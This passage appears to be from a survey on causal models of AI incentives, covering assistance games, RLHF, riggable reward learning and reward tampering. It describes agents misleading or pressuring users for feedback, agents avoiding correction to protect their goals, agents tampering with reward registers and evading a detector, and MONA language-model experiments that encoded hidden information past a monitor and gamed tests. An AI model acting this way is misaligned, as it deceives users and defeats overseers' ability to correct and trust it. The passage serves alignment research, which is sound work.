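| state → feedback or human action | yes | yes, as an information link |
| agent's action → feedback or human action in the same step | yes | no |
| feedback or human action → later rewards | yes | no |
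| preferences → reward | no | yes |
| feedback or human action → next state | no | yes |

In reward modelling, the user's preferences affect the reward only through the feedback. The agent's actions can also affect the feedback, which trains the reward model that sets the next reward. The shortest such path is $A_1 \to D_1 \to R_2$. Under the path rule, the agent may therefore have an incentive to sway the user.

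In the assistance game, the human's preferences have an arrow to every reward, but the human's actions have no arrow to any reward. The actions can still affect the rewards indirectly, by changing the world or by informing the agent, which observes them. The agent doesn't observe its rewards, so even at the end it may not know how well it has done.

The reward-modelling diagram also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots. Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, whereas Emmons and colleagues say RLHF can be seen as an algorithm for solving them. These descriptions are compatible. The person has hidden preferences in both RLHF and assistance games, and a developer may hope that training on feedback will satisfy those preferences, but the RLHF agent's own objective is the reward model's output.

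A common variant of RLHF collects all the feedback first and then freezes the reward model. The agent's later actions can't affect the feedback, so the path through the feedback disappears from the diagram. But if raters gave high marks to answers that only looked right, the frozen model will also score such answers highly, and the agent can exploit this without influencing anyone. The fault is in the function at the reward node, and the diagram doesn't show that function. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which language models optimised for human feedback learned to mislead people.

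### Solving the two-product example

The first section's two diagrams of the user and the assistant are small versions of these. Scoring the product against the report corresponds to reward modelling, and scoring it against the wish corresponds to assistance. The assistant's best expected scores are as follows:

| First action | Report is the standard | Wish is the standard |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
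| press | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When the product is judged against the report, the assistant should press and then make product a, which always matches the report but satisfies the user only half the time. In this diagram, the user's wish affects the match only through the report. Pressing makes the report independent of the wish, so the wish no longer affects the score. A true answer would lower the score by 0.2 without improving the match.

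If the match is judged against the wish, the assistant should ask. The report can then affect the match only through the assistant's choice of product, so its only value is the information it gives the assistant. A true report raises the chance of a match from 0.5 to 1, which outweighs the 0.2 penalty for asking.

With these numbers, setting its own standard isn't quite why the assistant presses, even though a path runs from the first action through the report to the match. The assistant hears the report before it makes the product, so it can match either report equally well. If asking didn't lower the score, both actions would score 1 and the assistant would have no reason to press.

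That changes if one product is harder to make. Suppose product b comes out faulty 40% of the time, and a faulty product never counts as a match. With the report as the standard, asking now scores $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ even if it carries no penalty, while pressing still scores 1. The assistant now gains by making sure the user names the easy product, although the diagram has not changed.

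### Learning a reward function that the agent can choose

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with an agent that asks its parents which career to pursue. The agent moves around a small grid, where its father is closer than its mother. If it should be a banker, it gets a reward of 10 for reaching some money, and if it should be a doctor, it gets 1 for reaching a stethoscope. It loses 0.1 each turn. The agent adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends, and if it asks neither, it gives each career a weight of one half.

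The researchers compare this agent with a counterfactual one, whose career is whatever the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her. They treat her answer as correct. The agent knows the probability of each combination of answers.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own standard | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
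| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four combinations equally likely | asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | asks the father, does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. In the second row, the agent could predict the answer but avoids asking, because the money still counts for half until someone gives the answer.

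Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. The report standard is riggable because pressing makes "a" the standard for certain, while asking gives "a" and "b" equal chances. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the reward function, so that learning only reveals those facts. The wish standard is uninfluenceable, and so is the process in the last row of the table.

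The third row meets one of these definitions but not the other. Asking either parent gives each career a probability of one half, so the agent cannot shift the average. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward function depends on whom the agent asks, so no fact about the environment determines it.

Such a process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play at chess, and the agent is supposed to try to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded when its opponent wins instead. The chance that a white victory is rewarded is one half either way, so the process is not riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its goal.

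In a causal graph, an influenceable reward function lies downstream of the agent's policy and an uninfluenceable one does not. The graph cannot show whether a process is riggable, because that depends on the probabilities. When the parents always agree, a modeller can draw the reward function as an effect of either the answer or the fact on which they agree. Both drawings fit the same behaviour, but only the one that uses the answer has a path from the agent's actions to the reward function.

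Uninfluenceable learning also has a practical drawback. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers have to decide a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

### Direct learning

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use the term direct learning for agents that maximise the intended reward function and treat whatever the user provides as evidence about it. They count the assistance game as an example. Such an agent has no reward model to manipulate, but it could still try to influence the evidence. They show that if three kinds of arrow are missing from the diagram, the agent's only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative about the intended reward function.

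1. **No arrow runs from the user's data to the state of the world.** This means that the data affects the world only through the agent. The assumption fails if the user's answers also appear as public reviews. An assistant whose user wants more customers could then gain from better reviews even if it learned nothing from them.
2. **No arrow runs from the intended reward function to the state.** Otherwise the data could also be a clue to how the world will develop. If users who want product b buy up the materials for it, a report of "b" tells the assistant about supplies as well as about the wish. The assistant might then influence reports in order to learn about supplies.
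3. **No arrow runs from the data to the reward.** This is the arrow that reward modelling has, and without it a favourable report is worth nothing in itself.

If the data has no arrow to the state or the reward, it can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. The agent will choose those actions as well as it can whatever the data, so changing the data helps only if it lets the agent choose better. And if the intended reward function has no arrow to the state, that function is the only relevant thing the agent can learn about from the data.

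The two-product diagram with the wish as the standard meets all three conditions, and in it the assistant gives up 0.2 to make the report informative. The full assistance game does not meet them, because the human's actions both provide the data and help change the world. In the office-supplies game, the robot would gain if the human made more paperclips, regardless of what it learned from watching. The result therefore applies to a user who only answers questions, but not to one who works alongside the robot.

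Even an incentive to get better information can be harmful. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences. Suppose the assistant in our example could threaten the user, which would always produce a true report without lowering the assistant's score. If the assistant were scored against the user's wish, threatening would score 1 and asking 0.8, because the assistant would always make the right product after a threat.

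The three missing arrows remove the assistant's reason to falsify what the user says, but they don't limit how it may obtain a true answer. The intended reward function should arguably include the user's dislike of threats. If it did, and the assistant gave that possibility enough weight, the assistant would ask politely, but the missing arrows don't guarantee this.

### A human who does not fit the model

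To learn from what people say or do, a direct learning agent needs a prior distribution over intended reward functions and a likelihood, the probability of each piece of data given each reward function. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent cannot learn the likelihood from data within the model, because it never observes the intended reward function or the resulting rewards, so the designer has to supply it. A natural choice, which they trace to the 2016 paper on assistance games, is to assume that the user is rational or Boltzmann-rational. But this assumption may not hold for a user whose behaviour the agent has corrupted.

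In the two-product example, suppose the wish is the standard but the designer wrongly assumes that users always report their wish truthfully. The assistant then treats reports from pressing and asking as equally good. It expects to score 1 by pressing and 0.8 by asking, so it presses, and on average it satisfies the user half the time. Allowing for random mistakes by the user doesn't help. With a Boltzmann-rational user and $\beta = 2$, the assistant would expect a true report 88% of the time after either action, and pressing would still look better by 0.2.

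This assistant behaves exactly like the one with the report as its standard, but for a different reason. It wants true information, not to hear "a" in particular, and is mistaken about where to get it. Their preferences would differ if asking were free and product b were harder to make. The assistant with the report as its standard would still press, while the one with the wrong likelihood would expect 0.8 from either action and have no reason to prefer pressing.

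An assistant with many users might notice that everyone it presses says "a". But to conclude that pressing distorts the reports, it would have to assume that asking does not. It can't check this assumption because it never sees the users' wishes, so the designer has to provide it or a similar one.

The likelihood can misdescribe a deceived user even when the user behaves sensibly. If the assistant hides a program's error messages, a user who approves the program may be judging reasonably from what they saw. But if the likelihood assumes that they saw everything, the assistant will treat their approval as evidence that they wanted a program like this one.

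Scoring the assistant by the true reward, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, is therefore not enough to rule out deception. They acknowledge that the assistant also needs an accurate model of the human. In their Minecraft experiments, the assistant learned how actions relate to goals from a simulated human, so what it learned could be no more realistic than the simulation.

A model of a rational human is a poor choice for that simulation, because the models that maximised reward predicted real players badly. Imitation is also limited, because the recorded players built either alone or with an experienced human helper. The recordings therefore contain little or no evidence about how people behave when an assistant pressures or deceives them.

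### Teaching and the choice of equilibrium

The assistance diagram has decision nodes for two players, a human and a robot, who share utility nodes. A path runs from the human's action to the robot's later action and then to the reward, so the human may have a reason to choose actions that inform the robot. The diagram doesn't show whether the human actually teaches, or what their signals mean. In the office-supplies game, a lone expert with $\theta = 0.49$ makes two staples and a teacher makes one staple and one paperclip, but the diagram is the same for both.

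It also doesn't show how the players settle on one solution when there are several. Suppose the assistant in the two-product example has asked, and the user can say either word. The players can agree that "a" means a, or that "a" means b.

| | Assistant takes words literally | Assistant reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| User speaks literally | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| User reverses the words | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Both agreements are optimal, but if each player follows a different one, they get the worst result. The choice between them is obvious with ordinary words, but may not be with a signal such as waiting for a turn. The nodes, arrows and utilities are identical in all four cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote in 2016 that finding an optimal pair of policies is different from solving the game, because a real robot has to handle coordination problems and uncertainty about the human's strategy. They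 left the choice between several optimal pairs to later work.

Emmons and colleagues narrow the choice by asking which human policies are plausible. One condition is that people take observations at face value. Someone who reads 37 degrees on a thermometer assumes the temperature is 37 degrees and doesn't treat the number as a coded message from the assistant. This condition restricts the function at the human's node. A causal influence diagram can include the restricted function by turning the human's decision into a chance node, but then it no longer represents the human's reasons for teaching.

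### What goes into a box

Besides splitting and merging nodes, a modeller can leave some out. In their comparison of frameworks, Everitt and colleagues omitted the reward model from the reward-modelling diagram and drew arrows straight from the feedback to the reward. They had to keep the node for the user's preferences, because pieces of feedback from the same user resemble each other as a result of those preferences. Without that node, the diagram would need some other way to account for the resemblance.

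A badly chosen node can hide the problem the diagram is meant to reveal. If we merged the wish and the report into one node called "what the user wants", the two standards in our example would have the same diagram, with an arrow from the first action to this node and another from the node to the match. A reader could not tell whether pressing changed the user's wish or only their report.

Treating preferences as one fixed node is also a modelling choice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows the human's preference to change from round to round. A diagram of that model would need a preference node for each round, and the modeller would have to decide whether to draw arrows from the assistant's actions to those nodes. If the arrows are there, the assistant can potentially gain reward by changing what the human wants.

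Such choices drew some of the criticism in researchers' online discussion of the 2019 paper. A reader objected that each box contains a complicated function, and that most of the information about a system is in these functions, not in the connections between boxes. Holtman's two agents illustrate this, since they share a diagram although only one of them lobbies. The same reader argued that the diagrams divide systems up in such different ways that it can be hard to compare them meaningfully. The diagram of an assistance game shows only that the agent somehow infers preferences from human actions. The diagram of iterated distillation and amplification, a method in which a user combines a weaker system's answers to easy questions to train a stronger system on a hard one, shows a fairly detailed training procedure.

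The authors agreed that deciding how much to put in each node is a modelling choice, and said that most of the diagrams had gone through several versions. But they replied that the proposals differ in how much detail they specify, and that drawing the diagrams makes this noticeable. They also said that causal influence diagrams have a precise meaning, which they had found hard to give to diagrams of information flow. This is a fair defence of the notation, but it does not answer the first objection.

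Another reader doubted that counterfactual oracles remove the incentive to manipulate, because the reward still comes from an automated system that might be open to manipulation or measure the wrong quantity. The authors accepted that their argument holds only if the system has neither flaw. The diagram represents these assumptions by having no arrow from the answer to the scoring system and a correct function at the reward node.

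The same reader also questioned what the utility node represents. Many systems run with a fixed policy after training and receive no reward. Everitt and colleagues call the utility of such a system a kind of fiction, but they say the diagram can still predict its behaviour because the system acts as if it were maximising its training reward. The reader replied that this is often untrue, because the goal that best explains a trained system's behaviour can differ from the one its designers trained it on. Everitt and colleagues agreed and said they should probably weaken the claim.

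The concession affects assistance games as much as reward modelling. Training searches for a program that scores well, and a program can score well in the training games without tracking its uncertainty about what the human wants. In that case, the diagram of the game describes the test the program passed, and the program may act for other reasons afterwards.

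## 2017–2021: reward tampering, which a plain MDP cannot identify

An agent that learns from feedback may get more reward by influencing the person who gives the feedback, or by interfering with the equipment that computes its reward, such as the scoring program or the camera that supplies the program's input. These are all forms of reward tampering. They are awkward to describe in an MDP because the reward function is part of the problem's definition and no action can change it.

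### True reward and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the MDP a second reward function. Their corrupt-reward MDP has a true reward function $\dot R$ and a corruption function $C$, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward of 1. $C_s$ therefore maps every true reward to 1 in the shower and leaves rewards elsewhere unchanged. The same notation also describes a real case in which a program playing a boat-racing game scored points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

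Their main negative result is that no agent can do well if every kind of corruption is possible. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows which environment it is in. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every environment has a mirror image in which the true reward is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function cancels the reversal, so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true rewards in the two environments add up to $t$. The worst-case regret of any policy is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. In the robot example, the agent can't tell whether the false reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

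Everitt and colleagues prove that even if only a few states are corrupt and high rewards are common, an ordinary reinforcement learner can have almost the highest possible regret. The same is true of an agent that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of maximising it directly, but has no way to learn which states are corrupt. Such an agent ends up preferring some particular observed value, which it may find in a corrupt state.

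Their remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it ought to stand in the shower. Suppose at most $q$ states are corrupt. The agent can then work out a state's true reward if it can ask about that state from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states of any kind. With $q = 2$, five states are enough, because at least three of the five answers must be correct.

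Assistance games only partly meet this condition, because a human's action gives information mainly about states reachable from the current one. In the same paper's two-state example, the robot always misperceives the human's action in the second state and has no relevant evidence from the first. It concludes that the human prefers the second state and stays there, although the human prefers the first.

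When decoupled feedback isn't available, the agent can limit the damage by quantilising, or choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, high rewards are common and the agent can stay in any state it chooses, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. One experiment used a small grid with four goal squares, each with a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, observed an average reward of 0.92 but earned a true average of 0.01. The best quantilising agent also observed 0.92 but earned 0.77. With only one goal square, the best quantilising agent earned 0.38.

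### Two environments with the same table

The corrupt-reward MDP can represent that a reward is false, but not how it became false. In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that alters its scorer from one that exploits a mistake in an unaltered scorer. They point out that we cannot tell from a standard MDP whether an agent tampers with its reward function, because that depends on which part of the environment we interpret as the reward function.

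A small example shows why a plain MDP cannot identify reward tampering. A robot is supposed to wash plates, and a program scores the result at every step. The robot starts in state 1 and has two actions, x and y.

| State | Reward per step | After x | After y | Kitchen A | Kitchen B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | no plates washed | no plates washed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | half the plates washed | half the plates washed |
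| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | all plates washed | no plates washed, scorer altered to give 1 |

The flat MDP consists of the first four columns, so it is the same for both kitchens. The best policy in both is to choose y, which finishes the task in kitchen A but rewrites the scoring program in kitchen B. A test for tampering that used only the flat MDP would give the same answer for both kitchens, so it would be wrong about one.

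A corrupt-reward MDP does distinguish kitchens A and B, since the true reward in state 3 is 1 in A and 0 in B. But suppose that in a kitchen C, state 3 means that the robot has put dirty plates in the rack, and the scoring program counts every plate in the rack as clean. The true reward is again 0 and the observed reward 1, so kitchens B and C have the same corrupt-reward MDP. A better scoring program would fix the problem in kitchen C but not in kitchen B, where the program was fine until the robot changed it.

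A factored MDP with labelled variables can distinguish all three. For kitchen B, it would have one variable for the plates and another for the scorer's setting, with arrows from the robot's action to the setting and from the setting to the reward. A causal influence diagram adds little to this when the question is whether the robot can gain by altering the scorer. The answer depends mostly on the labels, and a diagram that put the plates and the scorer into a single state node would be no more useful than the flat table.

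Labels are not quite enough to identify tampering in either notation. When a user corrects a scorer that started out faulty, the correction changes the setting and hence the later rewards, just as the robot's interference would. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the modeller to specify the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented reward function to end up correct. Tampering means causing one of these conditions to fail. The conditions form a set of state-action pairs, which the arrows of a diagram do not show.

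The diagram becomes more useful when the designer tries to remove the incentive to tamper by changing what the agent maximises. Some of the proposed designs need a separate objective for each time step, or a counterfactual in which the agent behaved differently. A diagram can show these alongside the actual scorer, whereas an MDP, flat or factored, has only one reward function and one decision maker.

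### Rocks and diamonds

The paper compares such designs in a gridworld where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At step $t$ the agent receives

$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

The designer wants diamonds, so $\theta^{\text{diamond}}$ should be 1 and $\theta^{\text{rock}}$ should be −1, but the two values are mistakenly swapped at the start. When the agent passes the square where the user stands, both parameters are set to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own square, which switches it between −1 and 1 when the agent steps there. The designer requires that the agent not walk around the user or visit the parameter squares, so avoiding a correction also counts as tampering.

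**Standard reinforcement learning** maximises the reward the agent actually receives. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, the mistaken and intended reward functions both give 0 per step, but a function with both parameters set to 1 gives 2. The optimal agent therefore sets both parameters to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function at step $t$, the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$ in the diagram shows that the agent can increase its reward by changing the reward function.

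**Current-reward-function optimisation**, which the paper traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 2007, removes that path. At step $k$, the agent evaluates every future state with its current reward function, so it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$. Changing the reward function at step 2 to one that gives higher rewards therefore adds nothing to the value of a plan made at step 1.

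However, the agent will use the new function to choose its actions at step 2. If the user corrects the parameters, the agent will start collecting diamonds, which the function at step 1 counts as a loss. An agent that takes such later changes into account has a reason to keep its reward function as it is. In the gridworld it avoids both the user and the parameter squares, and collects rocks. The diagram treats the agent at each step as a separate player with its own utility nodes, and contains the path

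$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3,$$

where $R^1_3$ is the reward at step 3 according to the function from step 1. This path represents Omohundro's argument that agents will want to protect their goals.

**The version that ignores later changes** plans as if it will always use its current reward function. This removes the arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$ as well, so no path to the agent's objective passes through $\Theta_2$. The optimal agent sets off to collect rocks. The user stands on its direct route and the agent has no reason to go around them, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds from then on. Holtman's agent follows the same principle.

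Like a safely interruptible agent, this one has no reason to resist or seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner, it would just collect rocks. It can also waste effort, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and then having to remove them after a correction. At each step, it plans in an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward function. That MDP is easy to write down, but it has no variable for later reward functions, so it doesn't show that the reward function might change.

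**A counterfactual reward function** is the one that would have been in force if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, which in this example is to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this policy the function would have come to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. As with the counterfactual oracle, the diagram has a second copy of most nodes, which represents events under the safe policy. The rewards come from applying that copy's reward function to the actual states. An MDP's transition probabilities don't specify what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently, so this design needs the functions and background noise of a structural causal model.

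| Design | What the optimal agent does | What the design removes | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard reinforcement learning | sets both parameters to 1, collects rocks and diamonds | nothing | – |
| current function, considering later changes | avoids the user and the parameter squares, collects rocks | effect of later functions on the objective | private, state-based, uninformative |
| current function, ignoring later changes | passes the user, leaves the parameter squares alone, collects diamonds | also their effect on the actions it plans | private, state-based |
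| counterfactual function | collects diamonds | effect of the actual functions on the objective | private, state-based, uninformative |

The assumptions in the last column correspond to missing arrows, much like the three that direct learning needs. A reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is state-based if the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is currently installed. It is uninformative if it gives no information about how the world will develop.

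Each assumption can fail. If other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent that considers later changes might also alter its reward function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

The best design depends on which failure the designer most wants to avoid. An agent that considers later changes to its reward function will protect that function from accidents, but also from its user. The counterfactual agent can prepare for corrections in advance, but it may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining this kind of learning with indifference to changes in the learning process, so that the user could still replace a process that went wrong.

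### When the reward function's input is false

An agent can also leave the reward function intact and give it false input. For example, a self-driving car might discover a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and so stop driving.

A POMDP can describe this because it separates the state, in which the car is miles away, from the observation that it has arrived. However, the reward in the standard POMDP, $R(s, a)$, depends on the true state, so the car gains nothing by fooling its sensors and may lose useful information. To represent the problem, Everitt and colleagues make the reward depend on observations and add a variable $\Theta^O_t$ for the relationship between state and observation. The agent can then gain reward along the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

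In their gridworld version, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, like taping a small picture to the camera lens. The best policy for a standard agent is to add four fake diamonds and go to the goal area. This also blinds the agent, which deters tampering somewhat if the agent needs to see. The deterrent disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

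Even when a model separates states from observations, the modeller has to decide what counts as tampering. A robot that turns its head changes what it sees, usually harmlessly. Putting a picture in front of a camera can be tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it and its relationship to the full state of the world hasn't changed. The modeller therefore has to name the features that matter for the task, such as the real diamonds, and specify how much their relationship to the observations may vary.

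One solution is a history-based reward function, which depends on all past actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the gridworld, it would reward an agent that moves one step up, then one step right, and then stops. This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but a designer who already knew the policy could program it directly. History-based rewards also don't prevent the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function can't penalise the agent once it has been replaced.

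The other solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's belief state. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a diamond is in the goal area, and then covers its lens with a picture of one. It will now see a diamond whether or not there is one, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.1}{1 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.9} = 0.1.$$

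A reward function that counts the diamonds in the image would give a reward of 1, while one that uses the agent's belief would give 0.1. Covering the lens is therefore pointless under the belief-based reward, provided the agent's world model accounts for the picture.

Belief-based rewards make the model that produces the beliefs a new target for tampering. One model might store 90% confidence that the task is finished as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the model changes from one to the other but the reward function stays the same, the function will reward the opposite behaviour. As with the reward function, an agent that considers such changes may have an incentive to preserve its current model, while one that ignores them does not. Belief-based rewards also require a reward function that interprets the beliefs correctly and observations that sometimes reveal whether the task is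 finished.

### REALab and decoupled approval

To study tampering experimentally, *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses a simulated 3D world where the reward signal is a physical object. A register consists of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes the number the agent reads as feedback. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading after that.

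The platform is based on a corrupt-feedback MDP, which extends the 2017 model in two ways. The designer can choose kinds of feedback other than rewards, and the agent can send a query at each step, such as a question about an action it might take. The true reward is used only to evaluate the agent.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this model in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) to design an agent that should not tamper. A supervisor gives each action an approval score that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the score at the current step. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other. It learns only from that score.

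Suppose the agent works half the time and tampers the other half. Working has an approval score of 1, while tampering has a score of 0 but adds 10 to the number the register shows.

| | Average feedback for "work" | Average feedback for "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 10 |
| Agent asks about an independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

In the second row, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about, so both averages rise by 5. The average for working is still higher by 1, the true difference in approval. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds in general if tampering adds the same amount to the feedback for every query. On average, the agent's policy then changes as it would have without any corruption.

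They tested several agents on a task in which small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the register was ever wrong by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| the same with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
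| approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Since the agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from the registers, its 6% rate is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly, reached the same rate. The approval agents that were not decoupled collected apples, but threw any register they came across on the way. Because they looked only one step ahead, they had no reason to seek out registers, but they still had a reason to use one within reach.

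The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that was not trained against it. The agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes.

These results come from a favourable setting in which the simulated supervisor was accurate and always available, because its approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real situations. It fails if taking an action raises the feedback specifically for queries about that action, as when an assistant persuades its user that persuasion is helpful.

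Uesato and colleagues made their prediction without a causal influence diagram, which could have been misleading here. A diagram with the policy as the decision and the number on the register as the utility would have a path from one to the other through tampering. An agent that maximised that number would use this path, since always tampering yields 10 and always working yields 1. But the algorithm doesn't maximise that number, because it ignores the effect of the action it takes and learns only from the query. They therefore analysed the learning algorithm step by step, without assuming that it maximises anything. With the same feedback function, tampering rose from 12% to 19% when they left out a correction for how often the Q-learning agent asks about each action.

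### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, applied short-sighted training with approval to language models, and this time a causal influence diagram supplied the prediction. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets plans in which an early step earns nothing undeserved by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. At step $i$, an ordinary agent maximises the immediate reward plus all expected future rewards, while a MONA agent maximises

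$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later.

In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from an action through later states to later rewards, so the agent may gain by influencing those states or rewards. The diagram for MONA does not count later rewards as utilities for the current action, so these paths no longer end at a utility. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A path from the action to the overseer's approval remains, so the agent may still have an incentive to make a bad action look good.

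Setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0 in an MDP would predict the same short-sightedness. The diagram also shows what would undo it. If the overseer saw the results before giving approval, the diagram would have an arrow from the next state to the approval, and the agent could again gain by influencing that state. The experiments confirmed that agents can learn multi-step reward hacks when approval depends on outcomes, even with short-sighted training.

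The three test environments each allow a different kind of hack.

- **Programming:** A language model writes tests for a problem and then writes code, which it must make consistent with the tests. It receives reward for valid and correct tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that almost no programming was needed to pass them.
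- **Loan applications:** A model rewrites an application and then decides whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality helps to predict how the loan will perform, but a monitor checks the rewritten text for references to it. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in a form that the monitor missed.
- **Blocks and a camera:** In a gridworld, the agent should score with one block. With ordinary training, it learned to obstruct the camera and score twice.

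MONA prevented the hack in all three environments. In the programming environment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but wrote better code, as measured by high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training. The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps per episode, so they provide little evidence about long tasks with language models.

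An agent trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first thought was a blunder. They do not recommend MONA for current systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't help with hacks that take a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. REALab's approval agents had the same weakness when they passed a register. Decoupling reduced it there, but only for corruption that affects all queries about equally.

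## 2021: tests that read incentives from a graph

The path rule tests only whether an agent could gain by influencing a variable. A designer may also want to know what the agent would benefit from seeing, what it will react to, and what it would change if it could. *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives a definition and a graphical test for each of these four questions, and proves that no test based on the graph alone could do better. Most of the definitions depend on causal information that an MDP does not contain.

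### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) sort causal questions into three levels, which they name after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One of their examples is a clinic with two treatments. Patients' ages, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are spread evenly over that range. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients older than 0.8 and treatment 1 to everyone else. In one version of the example, patients under 0.4 recover if they get treatment 0, and patients under 0.3 recover if they get treatment 1.

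| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| seeing | What share of the patients who got each treatment recovered? | 0 for treatment 0, 0.375 for treatment 1 |
| doing | What share would recover if everyone got the same treatment? | 0.4 for treatment 0, 0.3 for treatment 1 |
| imagining | Of the patients who got treatment 1 and did not recover, what share would have recovered with treatment 0? | 0.2 |

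The clinic's records favour treatment 1, but only because the doctors gave treatment 0 to the oldest patients. Treatment 0 is in fact better.

An agent that plans in an MDP normally reasons about interventions. The transition function gives the probabilities of each action's results, and the agent needs no other causal information to find the best policy. However, the transition function doesn't answer two kinds of question.

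A transition table may not show the effect of changing only part of the state. Suppose a recommender's state records a user's opinion and how much they click. The table may show that both change after a political post. It doesn't show what would happen to the clicks if someone restored the old opinion and left everything else alone, because that is not one of the recommender's actions.

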